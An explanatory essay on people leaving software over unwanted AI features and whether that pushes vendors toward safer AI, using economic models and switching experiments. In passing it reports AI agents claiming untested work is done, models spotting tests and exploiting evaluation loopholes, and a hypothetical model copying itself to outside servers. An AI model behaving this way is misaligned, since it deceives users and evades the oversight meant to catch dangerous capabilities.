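# Users who leave software over unwanted AI, and whether their leaving makes AI safer

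## What it means to leave over AI, and what would have to happen for it to matter

Since about 2023, the makers of widely used software have added generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to products people already had, mostly through ordinary updates. Google put AI summaries above its search results, Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into Windows, and similar features reached e-mail, word processors, browsers and phones. *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026) describes what one user encounters in a day: an AI summary on the weather forecast, Apple's writing tools in the menu that opens over selected text, an offer from Google's Gemini to summarise a long PDF, and a pop-up in the note-taking program Notion. Many such features are on by default. *Opt in or opt out?* (Here & Now, 2026), an item on American public radio, discussed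 an image-generation tool on Instagram that Meta, Instagram's owner, had by then paused.

*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that some people like AI features added to software right away and others find them annoying. Some of those who are annoyed turn the feature off, pay for a version without it, or switch to another vendor. This doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Departing users might push a vendor to reduce harm, but they might also push it to ship less AI, whether harmful or harmless, or to add an off switch and otherwise continue as before.

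Exit means that a user stops using a product or feature, which can range from switching it off to leaving the vendor altogether. Voice means complaining, criticising or campaigning to change a product, which a user can do without leaving. Both terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in 1970 when each corrects a failing organisation.

What people reject when they leave software over AI is not well defined. Enzor-DeMeo (2026), who runs Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, points out in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that AI has no agreed definition. Firefox's page translation, for example, relies on machine learning, a much older kind of AI than chatbots. He suspects that the production of new content is what divides people. So a user who wants "no AI" may be content to keep a good deal of it.

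### Forms of exit, from cheap to costly

The easiest response is to ignore the feature. This barely counts as exit, since the user hasn't withdrawn from anything and has to ignore the prompt again each time it appears. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains of apps that go on offering AI to people who keep dismissing it. The vendor may still learn something from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, if someone there checks how few people click.

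Turning off a feature that is on by default is an opt-out. It requires searching through the settings and sometimes giving up other features. Consumer Reports explains that Gmail users can turn off the writing suggestions one by one, but the single setting that covers all AI-related features also disables the spelling and grammar check. Meta offers no way to disable its AI completely in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Where a vendor puts a setting, and whether it is on or off by default, are part of what Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calls online choice architecture. The CMA's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022) uses the term for the whole environment in which people make decisions online, and notes that firms often use it to help consumers as well as to steer them. Another opt-out covers training, in which the vendor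 uses people's material to improve its models. Someone can like an AI feature and still refuse training, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) discusses the two opt-outs together but distinguishes between them.

Switching to a plan without the AI takes a little more effort. In May 2026, a user wrote on Microsoft's own help forum that "AI slop" was not going to improve the company's software and that it was time to switch to Apple (MX, *Micro$oft AI*, 2026). About fifteen seconds later, an AI-generated reply recommended the "Classic" versions of Microsoft 365, the office subscription, which come without Copilot. A user who follows that advice remains a Microsoft customer, and the protest shows up only in the sales figures for each plan.

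Users who change products face switching costs, which are the money, time, data or habits they must spend or give up to move. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) describe how these costs bind customers to a vendor when products are incompatible, and give the vendor market power over people who have already bought. E-mail is a mild example. Proton Mail, a Swiss service that sells itself on privacy, lets newcomers set up forwarding from Gmail in one click, according to the clean-energy news site CleanTechnica (2026), but free storage drops from 15 GB to 1 GB, and more storage costs money. The user also still has to give the new address to contacts such as the bank and the dentist. Changing vendors doesn't necessarily get a user away from AI, either. Proton has its own chatbot, though Singh notes that it has no access to a user's mail by default. Obsidian, a rival to Notion, by contrast leaves AI to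 plug-ins that the user has to add.

A vendor's churn, the share of a product's users or subscribers who leave in a given period, normally includes only users who switch products. It excludes opt-outs and most downgrades.

Self-hosting means running software or an AI model on one's own machine or server instead of a vendor's. It requires the most work from users, who have to supply the hardware, install updates and keep backups. It is also an odd way to withdraw from AI, because someone who leaves a vendor to self-host may well keep using AI by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

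People can move through these forms one after another. Furry Refuge's *Tech Companies Apparently Do Not Understand Why We Dislike AI* describes one such sequence. The blogger looks for a way to disable each new AI feature, uninstalls it if there is none, and, if that fails too, takes a pneumatic drill to the device and replaces it with something the blogger controls. The blogger would stop complaining about any AI feature that stayed off until the user chose it, so a different default would resolve most of this blogger's objection.

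### Three things a vendor can do in response

Suppose a vendor adds an assistant to its operating system. The assistant takes a screenshot every few seconds, so that the user can later ask where a document or message was, and sends the screenshots to the vendor's servers. Users object, and some leave.

The vendor might keep the assistant but store the pictures encrypted on the user's own machine, skip banking pages and password fields, and delete everything after a day. That would be "safer deployment," a change that keeps an AI function but lowers the expected harm to users or others. The vendor might instead remove the assistant or take its icon off the taskbar. That would be "less AI," a change that removes AI functions or makes them less prominent, whatever their risk. Or the vendor might leave the assistant unchanged and add a setting that turns it off, which would be "more control."

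These changes differ in who they leave exposed, though a campaigner could see any of them as a win. Suppose a friend sends the user a private message, and the assistant captures it along with the rest of the screen. Encryption and the one-day limit protect the friend a good deal. The new setting protects her only if the user turns the assistant off, and she has no way of knowing whether the user has. Removing the icon does nothing for her if the assistant keeps capturing the screen in the background. Removing the assistant ends the risk but also any good it did, and if it used to warn people about fraudulent web pages, total harm could even go up.

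These categories can overlap. A vendor that ships the assistant switched off makes it less prominent and also reduces harm, since fewer machines capture anything. More control is the easiest of the three to mistake for safety, but a switch leaves the feature just as risky for everyone who keeps it on. Enzor-DeMeo, who made a switch for all of Firefox's AI features one of his first decisions as chief executive, argues that trust starts with control, and he may be right about trust.

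### Reasons for leaving, and which of them concern safety

Some people leave because of clutter and slowness, and most of what Singh describes is clutter. Others leave over price. The AI Downside's *‘A Real Lesson in How Not to Treat Your Customers’* (2026) collects complaints from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, including some from paying users who cancelled after a vendor retroactively lowered their usage limits or charged more for AI features they could not fully use. Users in the same threads also complain of errors by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which report jobs as done when they aren't. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) describes users who objected on privacy grounds after finding that Google's Gemini app would not run until they agreed to let Google train on their data. All of these are anecdotes picked by an anonymous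 blog that exists to document AI's downsides, so they show that these reasons occur, but not how common they are.

Ethical objections can have little to do with the product. The technology writer Anil Dash (2025) reported that nearly everyone he spoke with at an event agreed that language models can be interesting as a technology and that the big companies behind them are "decidedly awful". Someone who holds that view might leave a product because of who makes it, even if it works well. Finally, some people fear wider harm, from a flood of false information to the loss of human control over very capable systems.

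If safety means less expected harm to users or to others, then fear of wider harm is a safety reason for leaving, while price and clutter are not. Errors matter for safety when they can cause harm. A clumsy suggested reply hurts nobody, but an agent that reports untested code as tested may put a fault into a program other people rely on. Privacy is more contentious because researchers who use "AI safety" for accidents, misuse and loss of control often classify data collection separately, though the harm is obvious to a person whose medical letters have ended up on a vendor's server. Whether an ethical reason counts depends on the objection. Anger at how a firm obtained its training material concerns a wrong to others, but no change in the system's behaviour would address it.

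Even AI features that users see as clutter can sometimes be a safety problem. An AI summary that readers cannot avoid is a nuisance when it is correct, but it could harm them if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

Wider harm is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the purchase. Someone who cancels a subscription for fear of what AI may do to society bears the whole burden of leaving and gets almost none of the protection, if there is any. By contrast, someone who leaves because the software stores their files badly gets the benefit themselves.

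In practice, people's reasons are mixed. Free Press Journal's *Instagram Faces Backlash As Creators Reportedly Claim Meta AI Disrupts Feed* relays second-hand claims that people object to AI features that dominate the feed, automated moderation that wrongly flags legitimate accounts, and the collection of data for training without consent. The mixture is unsurprising, and one creator could easily have all three objections.

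Some exits work against a safeguard. When Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, stopped serving minors in September 2026, several users quoted by The AI Downside said they would cancel rather than prove who they were. Their reason is privacy, which many people would count as a safety reason, but their leaving, if it had any effect, would press the company to drop a protection for children.

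### Five steps from leaving to safer AI

For exit to improve safety, five things have to happen:

1. Users notice a risk.
2. They blame the product for it.
3. They have an alternative.
4. They leave in numbers that the vendor can see.
5. The vendor reads the reason correctly and repairs the risk.

The evidence that follows, such as surveys, migration counts and vendors' changes of course, supports the claim that leaving makes AI safer only to the extent that it shows one or more of these steps happening.

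Noticing a risk is difficult because the dangerous part of a feature is often hidden. With the screen assistant, a user sees a new icon and perhaps hears a louder fan, but can't tell from the desktop whether the vendor encrypts the pictures or how long it keeps them. Users depend on security researchers, journalists or leaks to find out. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a paper in the sociology of law, describes a similar problem. It calls the point at which people perceive a previously unnoticed injury "naming", and the point at which the injury becomes a grievance "blaming". It argues that both are subjective and unstable, and that formal disputes are a tiny fraction of the events that could have led to one. It also suggests that better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with what they buy because they expect more, not because the goods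 are worse. If the same is true of software, the people who protest about a risk may not be the people most exposed to it.

Users can blame the wrong thing even when the harm is obvious. If thieves get hold of a screenshot and use it to empty a bank account, the victim will probably suspect a weak password or the bank long before the assistant.

For leaving to matter, the user needs an alternative that avoids the problem they are leaving over, and they have to be able to switch to it. Employees use the system their employer bought. Someone whose whole family is on WhatsApp cannot usefully move alone, which is the kind of network effect that Farrell and Klemperer discuss alongside switching costs as a source of lock-in. If every rival ships a similar assistant with the same weakness, switching does not remove the risk.

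Some users drop out at each step between being exposed to a risk and leaving because of it, and these losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 users are exposed and half of those remaining drop out at each step. Then 500 notice the risk, 250 blame the product, 125 have somewhere to go, and about 62 leave. The halves are invented, and the true shares could be much higher or lower. But a very low share at any one step is enough to keep the final number small. If only one user in a hundred notices the risk, no more than ten can leave because of it, however easy leaving is.

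The vendor then has to be able to distinguish those few from ordinary churn. A cancelled subscription shows up in revenue, but a person who blocked telemetry and then stops using a free program may leave no trace, and people who worry about privacy seem the most likely to have blocked it. The pressure on the vendor comes from marginal users, who are so close to indifferent between staying and leaving that a small change can tip them. A user who would put up with anything gives the vendor no reason to change the product.

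The company then has to work out why users left. Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman, compares two unhappy diners. One tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked, and the message is clear even if she ignores it. The other stops coming, and the restaurant has to guess why. If a software firm loses 62 customers over stored screenshots in a month when several hundred leave over a price rise, it may reasonably conclude that it should cut the price.

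Even a company that guesses correctly might not fix the problem. Moving the pictures onto users' machines and encrypting them might take a team of engineers months, while hiding the icon takes an afternoon and could win back just as many customers if the icon was all they could ever see.

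## Economic theory: when losing customers makes a firm safer

Hiding an icon is far cheaper than encrypting users' files. Which of these a vendor will do depends on that cost, on which users would leave, and on how much those users can tell about the product. Economists studied the last two questions around 1970, using railways and used cars as examples, and a few have recently begun to study AI.

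### Who leaves first

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about decline that a firm could still repair. He argues that any organisation slips now and then, and that what matters is whether its managers find out in time. Exit by customers can alert them, because sales fall and the managers look for the cause. But this works only if some customers are alert enough to leave and provide the warning, while others are slow enough to stay and keep money coming in as the firm fixes the problem. If everyone left at the first lapse, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix anything.

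A price rise first drives away the customers who valued the product least, but Hirschman argues that a decline in quality may first drive away those who valued it most, because they mind the decline more and will pay extra for something better. These alert customers would also have complained the loudest had they stayed. He came to the idea in Nigeria, where the state railway kept performing badly although lorries competed with it even over long distances. The shippers who most needed good service had switched to lorries. Because the railway could count on public money, losing their business did it little harm, and it no longer had to deal with their complaints.

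Something similar could happen to a software vendor. Suppose the few users who read privacy documentation and file bug reports all abandon an operating system because of its screen-recording assistant. The vendor loses a little revenue and most of the people who check its product for free, and the remaining users are less likely to notice the next weakness. How far this carries over is uncertain, because Hirschman's argument depends on the leavers falling silent, as shippers do when they switch to lorries and no longer have a reason to think about trains. People who leave Windows can keep writing about it for years.

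Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, keeps such people from leaving for a while. A loyal user complains first, and the firm has reason to listen because the user could still leave.

A firm also learns little from customers' exit if its rivals' products get worse at the same time. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers switching between firms in both directions, so each firm's sales hold steady. If all the large vendors add similar assistants in the same year, unhappy users may switch between them and leave each vendor with about as many users as before.

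### The user whose leaving counts

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, asks how good a product a firm will make if it charges everyone the same price. To sell to x customers at quality s, the firm can charge at most P(x, s), which is what the marginal customer, the one closest to not buying, will pay. If the firm improves quality a little, it can raise the price only by what this customer thinks the improvement is worth, so its revenue rises by x × ∂P/∂s per unit of quality. The benefit to customers is the sum of what each of them thinks the improvement is worth. For a given number of customers, the firm therefore supplies too little quality if the average customer values an improvement more than the marginal one does, and too much if the average customer values it less.

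Say a service has 100 users, and encrypting their files would be worth $1 a month to the average user but only 10 cents to the one closest to quitting. If the service adds encryption, it can raise its monthly price by 10 cents without losing that user, and collect another $10 a month. If encryption costs $50 a month, the service won't provide it, even though its users value it at $100 in total.

Spence's result depends on which users are marginal, and Hirschman's argument suggests that this changes over time. While privacy-minded users are still deciding whether to leave, a vendor has good reason to please them and may even do more for privacy than its average user would pay for. Once they have left, the marginal user cares less about privacy.

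Switching costs determine how close a user is to leaving. Farrell and Klemperer describe a pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs, in which firms compete hard for new customers and charge them more once they are tied in. An unwanted feature added after sign-up can work like that later price rise. A low introductory price may have given customers some compensation in advance, but few people who chose an e-mail provider in 2010 can have bargained over what AI it would add.

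Suppose a new feature bothers users by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $5 a month, and a rival product is otherwise just as good. Users leave if the bother exceeds the cost of switching, spread over the months ahead. If switching costs the equivalent of $4 a month, 20% of users leave. If it costs $4.75, only 5% leave, although the average user would still pay $2.50 a month to be rid of the feature.

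### An invented vendor does its sums

Whether the vendor should worry about one user in twenty depends on what the feature earns. Take an invented vendor that makes $10 a month from each user, and an AI feature that adds $1. If a share q of users leave because of the feature, keeping it pays as long as

(1 − q) × 11 > 10,

which means until q passes 1/11, or about 9.1%. So the vendor keeps the feature if 5% leave and drops it if 20% do. The more the feature earns, the more departures the vendor can absorb. At $2 a user, the threshold rises to one in six.

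Suppose the vendor has 100,000 users and 12% of them leave. It could do nothing, remove the feature, which would bring all 12,000 back, or repair a security weakness in the feature at a cost of $60,000 a month. Assume, generously, that all 12,000 would also hear about the repair, believe in it and return.

The vendor could instead add an off switch, like the one in Firefox, for $2,000 a month. The switch brings back 9,000 of the users who left, and they pay $10 each because they don't use the feature. Another 10,000 users who had never thought of leaving also turn the feature off, and the vendor loses $1 on each.

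Finally, suppose that for each user who keeps the feature on, it does $3 of harm a month to outsiders, such as friends whose messages it records. The repair cuts this to 30 cents.

| Response | Users with the feature on | Users without it | Vendor's monthly profit | Monthly harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 88,000 | 0 | $968,000 | $264,000 |
| Remove the feature | 0 | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
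| Repair it | 100,000 | 0 | $1,040,000 | $30,000 |
| Add an off switch | 78,000 | 19,000 | $1,046,000 | $234,000 |

The off switch earns slightly more than the repair, and per dollar spent it is far ahead. It wins back $80,000 of margin for $2,000, which is $40 per dollar, while the repair wins back $132,000 for $60,000, or $2.20 per dollar. In general, let s be the number of users who return for the switch, u the number of others who use it to turn the feature off, and r the number who return for the repair. The switch wins back more margin per dollar when

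(10s − u) / cost of the switch > 11r / cost of the repair.

A cheap enough switch meets this condition even if many more people would return for the repair. The two options are closer in total profit, and the repair would earn more if only 8,000 leavers came back for the switch.

Once the switch exists, the vendor has less reason to make the repair, which would otherwise have paid for itself. Only 3,000 leavers remain, and winning them back would bring in $33,000. Even if all 19,000 people who had turned the feature off turned it on again, the repair would bring in a total of $52,000, less than its $60,000 cost.

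If harm to outsiders were counted, the repair would rank first, removal second and the off switch third. But the vendor's profit doesn't depend on that harm, so raising the harm from $3 to $300 a user wouldn't change how the vendor ranks the four responses, unless users left on the outsiders' behalf or a court or regulator made the vendor pay for the harm.

### What customers can see

The assumption that users would believe in the repair was generous. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows that a market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners will sell a car for a price equal to its quality, and buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, and at a price p, only owners of cars of quality p or less will sell. The average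 quality of the cars on offer is then at most p/2, so a buyer values the average car at no more than three-quarters of p, and nobody buys at any price.

The analogy to Akerlof's used cars is loose, because the quality of his cars is fixed, whereas a software vendor chooses how safe to make its product. The problem may be worse with software, though, because the vendor can save money by lowering quality that buyers can't see. If two assistants look identical and only one encrypts what it records, customers won't pay its maker more to cover the cost of encryption. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies, all of which give buyers something besides the product itself to judge by.

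People disagree about how much users can tell about an AI product's safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, calls the day-to-day safety and reliability of consumer AI products "fairly transparent". Anyone can look up how often a model hallucinates, or presents invented claims as fact, and reviewers document how reliable its code is. Trout also expects that a company that solved hallucination would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition should reward safety here. Some problems are less visible, though. Most users probably don't know what data a product collects about them, and some people have had delusions that a chatbot slowly reinforced.

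The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that customers can judge more serious risks. It reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a developer's own tests can miss these capabilities, a customer who compares published scores is unlikely to detect them. Most risk management remains voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law.

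The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different faults. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a precedent will eventually find out and may cancel, but has no way of finding out whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, but they are unlikely to have done so to keep subscribers.

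### A model of who pays for safety

Many people use AI through a business that has bought access to somebody else's model. In the theoretical paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out who would pay for safety in that case. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers, and one provider supplies the language model to all of them. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty, and the provider pays nothing.

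The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes with the other agencies for customers. Everyone maximises profit:

Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

Firm's profit = sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − firm's safety spending

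Safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the amount of safety data the firm adds and n the amount behind the provider's model. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's data, which suits the firm's own business less well. The penalty for imperfect training is b, and β governs how quickly more data reduces it. The remaining term, a, is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model.

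Each firm then has a target K for total safety training, and supplies whatever the provider has not:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. A firm aims for a higher level of safety when accidents are expensive and a lower level when safety data is expensive.

Competition works through A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Much of its gain comes from those rivals and so adds nothing to the industry's total profit. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, which is Tsoy's main result. For example, if three firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, then under the formulas their target is about 29% above the level that maximises industry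 profit.

This result is limited because the level that is best for industry profit is a low standard. In the same example, the target is about 9% *below* the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the products to the profits. Firms also overshoot that level only if there are more of them or their products are more alike. But adding competitors does not always add safety. With ten firms instead of two, and everything else equal, each sells less and has less to gain from a lower cost per unit, so the target falls by about a third. Total investment can recover when there are many firms, because the provider then has more paying customers and does more of the training itself.

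The provider in this model invests in safety only because firms will pay more for a safer product. Under a flat subscription, the negotiated price covers the cost of running the model plus a share of each firm's gain from using it. If that share is one half, the provider pays the full cost of an improvement but receives half of the benefit. If ρ is also one half and firms still add data, the provider supplies about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms then supply the rest, so the shortfall costs them money but doesn't make the chatbot less safe. If the provider does all the training, nobody makes up the shortfall. Charging by the amount of text processed further weakens the provider's incentive to invest.

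In an appendix, Tsoy lets the firms threaten to move to a rival provider, and finds that the threat lowers the fee but doesn't change investment in safety. This is because a better outside offer changes how the two sides divide the gain from the model, but not the value of a little more safety. The appendix is brief and covers rivals much like the original provider, so it doesn't rule out that a markedly safer rival would change the result. A firm that actually moves to an open-weight model generally ends up with less safety training, because no provider is adding any.

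In the model, regulation has more effect than the threat of leaving. A binding minimum standard raises investment, and so do fines for accidents, as long as more training can prevent most accidents. But a very strict standard can drive the provider out of the market. Moving liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

Tsoy states several limits. The firms are all alike, access to the model never drives a competitor out of business, regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and the results depend on particular equations. The analysis covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its measure of market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety investment can rise or fall. It can fall because safer firms have lower costs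 and sell more, which brings more accidents.

The model is also limited as evidence about exit, because its travellers respond to prices and never to accidents. Any reaction they have to an accident is already included in b, as part of the firm's loss of reputation. Tsoy therefore assumes that accidents cost firms money and shows how firms behave if they do.

### Why a business may press harder than a consumer

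Businesses are more likely than people at home to lose money from accidents. The travel agency has to answer for what its chatbot tells other people, but someone who runs a screen-recording assistant will probably never hear from the friend whose messages it captured. When buyers are held responsible, part of the harm to others becomes a cost to them, which they can raise with the vendor.

A customer's size also helps. Suppose a hospital group holds 10,000 of the invented vendor's 100,000 accounts. That 10% share is enough to pass the 9.1% threshold, and the group's purchasing department can tell the vendor exactly what it objects to before the vendor loses the revenue.

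Business buyers can also ask for the kind of guarantees Akerlof described. According to Trout, vendors practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell AI to large companies. Some AI vendors already promise to cover customers' legal costs if someone sues over copyright. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to check how likely they are.

But Trout thinks businesses are worse placed than consumers to judge an AI system. Building one into a company's operations has far-reaching consequences that are hard to foresee, and the system's complexity, undisclosed training data and rapid changes make it extremely difficult to assess fully. A consumer mostly needs to know whether the answers are good. So businesses may have more reason than consumers to demand safety but know less about what to demand. They also have little reason to press for protection against harms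 they will never have to pay for.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt third parties, and small, frequent accidents from rare disasters. Bad advice from a chatbot hurts the customer who asked for it. In another of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious crimes online before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought anything from the firm, and the model isn't on sale yet, so there is no subscription to cancel.

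Even people who leave may not escape the harm. Hirschman pointed out that parents who move their child from a poor state school to a private one still live in a society that the state school helps to shape.

Economists call it a market failure when buyers and sellers, each pursuing their own interest, leave everyone worse off than they need be. A standard cause is uncompensated harm to outsiders, and rare disasters add other causes. Preventing a disaster wins few sales, because customers can't easily tell a product that avoided one from a product that was never at risk. Much of the research into prevention is expensive at the start, and competitors can copy the results. When more firms share the market, each has fewer sales from which to recover that expense. Trout concludes that competition among the leading AI companies is causing a "race to the bottom" on catastrophic risk, and proposes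 compulsory insurance as a remedy. Trout's employer would presumably welcome compulsory insurance, though it did not fund Trout's research.

The evidence for such a race is weaker than the theory. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's closure of a team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence fits the idea that companies neglect rare disasters, but it doesn't show that they do so because they are competing for customers.

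A disaster at one firm could frighten customers away from the whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up a joint institute that inspects plants and grades their operators, and Trout regards it as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But they did so only after an accident, and the institute had the backing of federal regulators who could revoke a licence. Without such backing, a shared reputation tempts each firm to spend less on safety and rely on the care others take.

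### When losing customers makes a firm less careful

Lost sales can also make a firm less safe. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that mainly fears ruin from an accident takes extra care, sometimes more than is efficient, while one that mainly fears ruin from poor sales cuts back on care to save money. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins, though a shortage of cash could have led to these results in other ways.

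Many AI companies are young and depend on investors' money, and Trout expects them to worry more about falling behind than about a rare lawsuit. If users left such a company after a safety scare, it might hire more safety engineers, but it might also rush out its next model to win them back.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI providers and 51 customer groups, mainly to study how benchmark design affects the industry. Customers in the simulation can react to safety incidents, and they do switch providers afterward. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading provider's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, and the share had recovered only to about 68% when the run ended.

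Customers in the simulation leave according to a rule that Dave and colleagues chose. Each incident lowers customers' satisfaction with the provider by a fixed penalty, from 0.01 for a minor incident to 0.20 for a critical one. The penalty weighs more heavily on a provider with a large market share, and it halves in about two months. Dave and colleagues also set the switching costs, which are higher for organisations than for individuals. The 36 points therefore follow from these assumptions and are not evidence of what real customers would do. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

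Their rules for the providers suggest one. In the version of the simulation that runs without language models, a provider shifts 12% of its budget from research to safety after a critical incident, and the shift fades over the following months. When its market share falls, the provider instead moves 3% of its budget from research into product work, which in this simulation also makes it harder for customers to leave.

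## Experiments on switching, defaults and AI labels

Real switching costs, unlike those in the simulation by Dave and colleagues, are hard to observe because someone who stays with a product may like it, dread switching or never have considered it. An experiment can help separate these explanations by moving people to another product and recording who goes back.

### Paying people to use another search engine

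Allcott, Castillo and colleagues did this with Google and Bing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults with desktop or laptop computers through Prolific, a platform for paid survey-takers. The results cover 1,461 of the 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. These 1,461 met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google, and they were younger and better educated than American adults overall. Three of the five economists on the study have worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied data from Bing.

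The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine, then showed them how to set it. This meant that everyone saw the question and no one had to find the setting themselves. Only 1.2% chose Bing. Among the few participants who already used Bing, 14% chose Google.

The researchers offered a second group of Google users $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Bing's share of their searches rose to 31% with the $1 offer, 64% with $10 and 74% with $25. Many of them were therefore marginal users who would switch for $1, while others turned down $25. When the payments ended, the researchers asked this group to choose a default again, with the same help as before. Of those who had switched, 33% chose to stay with Bing, evidently because two weeks of using it had changed their minds. In a later survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected,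 and 57% said they had got used to it.

A third group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, after which they heard no more about it. Four in five accepted. Bing's share of their searches fell to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people who still used Bing why they did, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. If the people who answered were typical, about a fifth of those who had accepted the offer were still using Bing out of inertia after two months.

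The third group resembles users whose software gains an AI feature in an update, although the participants had agreed to the change and earned money from it. A vendor that checked its telemetry two months after such an update could mistake people who had forgotten about the setting for satisfied users.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people who took the $10 offer for two weeks, using the extension to secretly reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page. These participants clicked on the top result much less often and rated Bing lower than the others did, so they seem to have noticed. Yet Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points.

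### Inertia, beliefs and quality

To divide Google's lead among its causes, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. In the model, the share of people who use the search engine that did *not* come with their browser is

(1 − φ) × S(q − c).

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the choice, q is how much better or worse the others think the alternative is, and c is the burden of switching, spread over time. Tastes differ, so S gives the share of attentive people who would pick the alternative at a given net advantage.

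The estimated switching cost is only 0.4 cents per two weeks, but inattention is common, with φ at 34%. The median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. This 21-cent difference matters because so many people are close to indifferent.

The team then simulated the American desktop market with different obstacles removed:

| Simulated change | Google's share | Change in benefit per user per year |
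|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Everyone pays attention and switching costs nothing | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Both of these changes | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

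Correcting people's beliefs lowers Google's share by 9.2 percentage points. Removing inertia alone raises its share slightly, because more people are stuck with Bing on Microsoft's Edge browser than with Google on Chrome. Making both changes lowers Google's share by 13.1 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because many Google users have two reasons to stay, the default and a low opinion of Bing, and removing one leaves the other in place. The remaining 75.8% would choose Google even if they were attentive and well informed.

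Removing inertia barely changes market shares, but it gives users 92% of the benefit they would get from removing all the obstacles to switching. Making it easier to leave can therefore help users a good deal even when vendors see almost no net movement of customers, much as Hirschman described for firms that swap dissatisfied customers with one another.

If the same is true of software without AI, a rival will gain more from trials than from easier switching, because people may underrate software they have never used. But search engines are unusually easy to leave, since users have no files to move and no colleagues to persuade. The experiment also did not study people avoiding AI. Among Bing users, 29% gave its AI features as a reason for using it, while 8.7% of Google users cited Google's.

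### Choice screens and privacy warnings

Google has had to show a choice of search engines on new Android phones in the European Union since a competition ruling in 2018. The economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that this screen had only a small effect on market shares, and Allcott and colleagues cite this as consistent with their own results. The screen's design could still make a difference. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a trial with fifteen groups on computers and iPhones. Some iPhone users get a list of search engines with Google last, and others get a list without Google. The trial changes settings on people's own devices, whereas an earlier Mozilla study tested choice screens in a simulated environment.

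The wording of a privacy warning can have a larger effect. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35, with 50 coins equal to one dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data, which was either their age, gender and income range or their answers to tests of their preferences, depending on their group. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Comparison groups faced the same odds of the same surcharge from a lottery instead of a leak.

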